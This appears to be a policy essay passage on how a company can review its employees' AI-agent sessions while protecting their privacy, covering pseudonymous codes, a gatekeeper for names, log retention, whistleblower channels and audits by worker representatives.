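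Hiding employees' identities from reviewers is difficult because misuse may appear only as a pattern across sessions. An employee who copies a small part of a confidential file every day for a month may look innocent in each session. If every session got a new random code, reviewers would not see the connection. A fixed code for each person would solve this, but a reviewer who identified someone once could then recognise them in every session. The company could limit this by changing the codes every few months. It could also add a general job description, such as "database engineer", so that reviewers can tell whether a task was part of the person's work.

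The gatekeeper causes less delay than an employer might fear. If an agent is about to do damage at night, the company can stop it at once without knowing who started it. The company needs the name only to find out what happened, which can usually wait until the gatekeeper is at work. Suspected theft may be more urgent, because the person could still have access to the company's systems, but the company could suspend the coded account first and ask for the name afterwards. A gatekeeper chosen by the staff might be tempted to warn a friend, so two people should handle any case that may lead to dismissal.

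Of the safeguards in the table, short retention weakens oversight the most, because nobody can check a deleted log. Companies often discover data theft months later, when a customer list turns up at a competitor. As a compromise, the company could keep the agent's commands and the changes it made for a year, but delete the employee's instructions and approval times after a month unless someone had flagged the session. An investigator who opened an unflagged session after that month would know what the agent did but not whether anyone had asked for it, so some cases would stay unsolved. For a high-risk system, the company would also need to check that it was still keeping what Article 26 requires.

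Whistleblowers need a reporting channel outside the systems that the company monitors. An independent organisation could run it, as Apollo proposes, on a website that staff reach from their own devices. This wouldn't protect an engineer who has already used an agent to check a suspicion, so the company should also forbid searching session logs to find people who have reported wrongdoing. It could still search the logs to investigate leaks of trade secrets, but only if someone outside the management chain approved the search first. These rules would also protect some leakers, but a company that wants its staff to report safety problems should accept that.

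Worker representatives could audit this without reading many sessions. In the example with 500 staff, there would be 220 requests for names a year, and a representative could check whether the reviewer had confirmed the flag and given a proper reason for each one. Representatives could also sample the access records to see whether anyone had opened sessions without a flag. They would need some technical training or their own expert, as German works councils can have. They may also be too lenient with colleagues, or share management's wish to keep an embarrassing case quiet, as a police chief and a police union might. Outside auditors should therefore see the same records at any company whose AI systems could harm the public.

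Executives' sessions should go through the same process. A reviewer who reports to the chief technology officer cannot be expected to confirm a flag on that officer's session, so the company would have to send such flags directly to an independent board or the outside auditors. Exempting executives would weaken oversight more than any of the safeguards above would.
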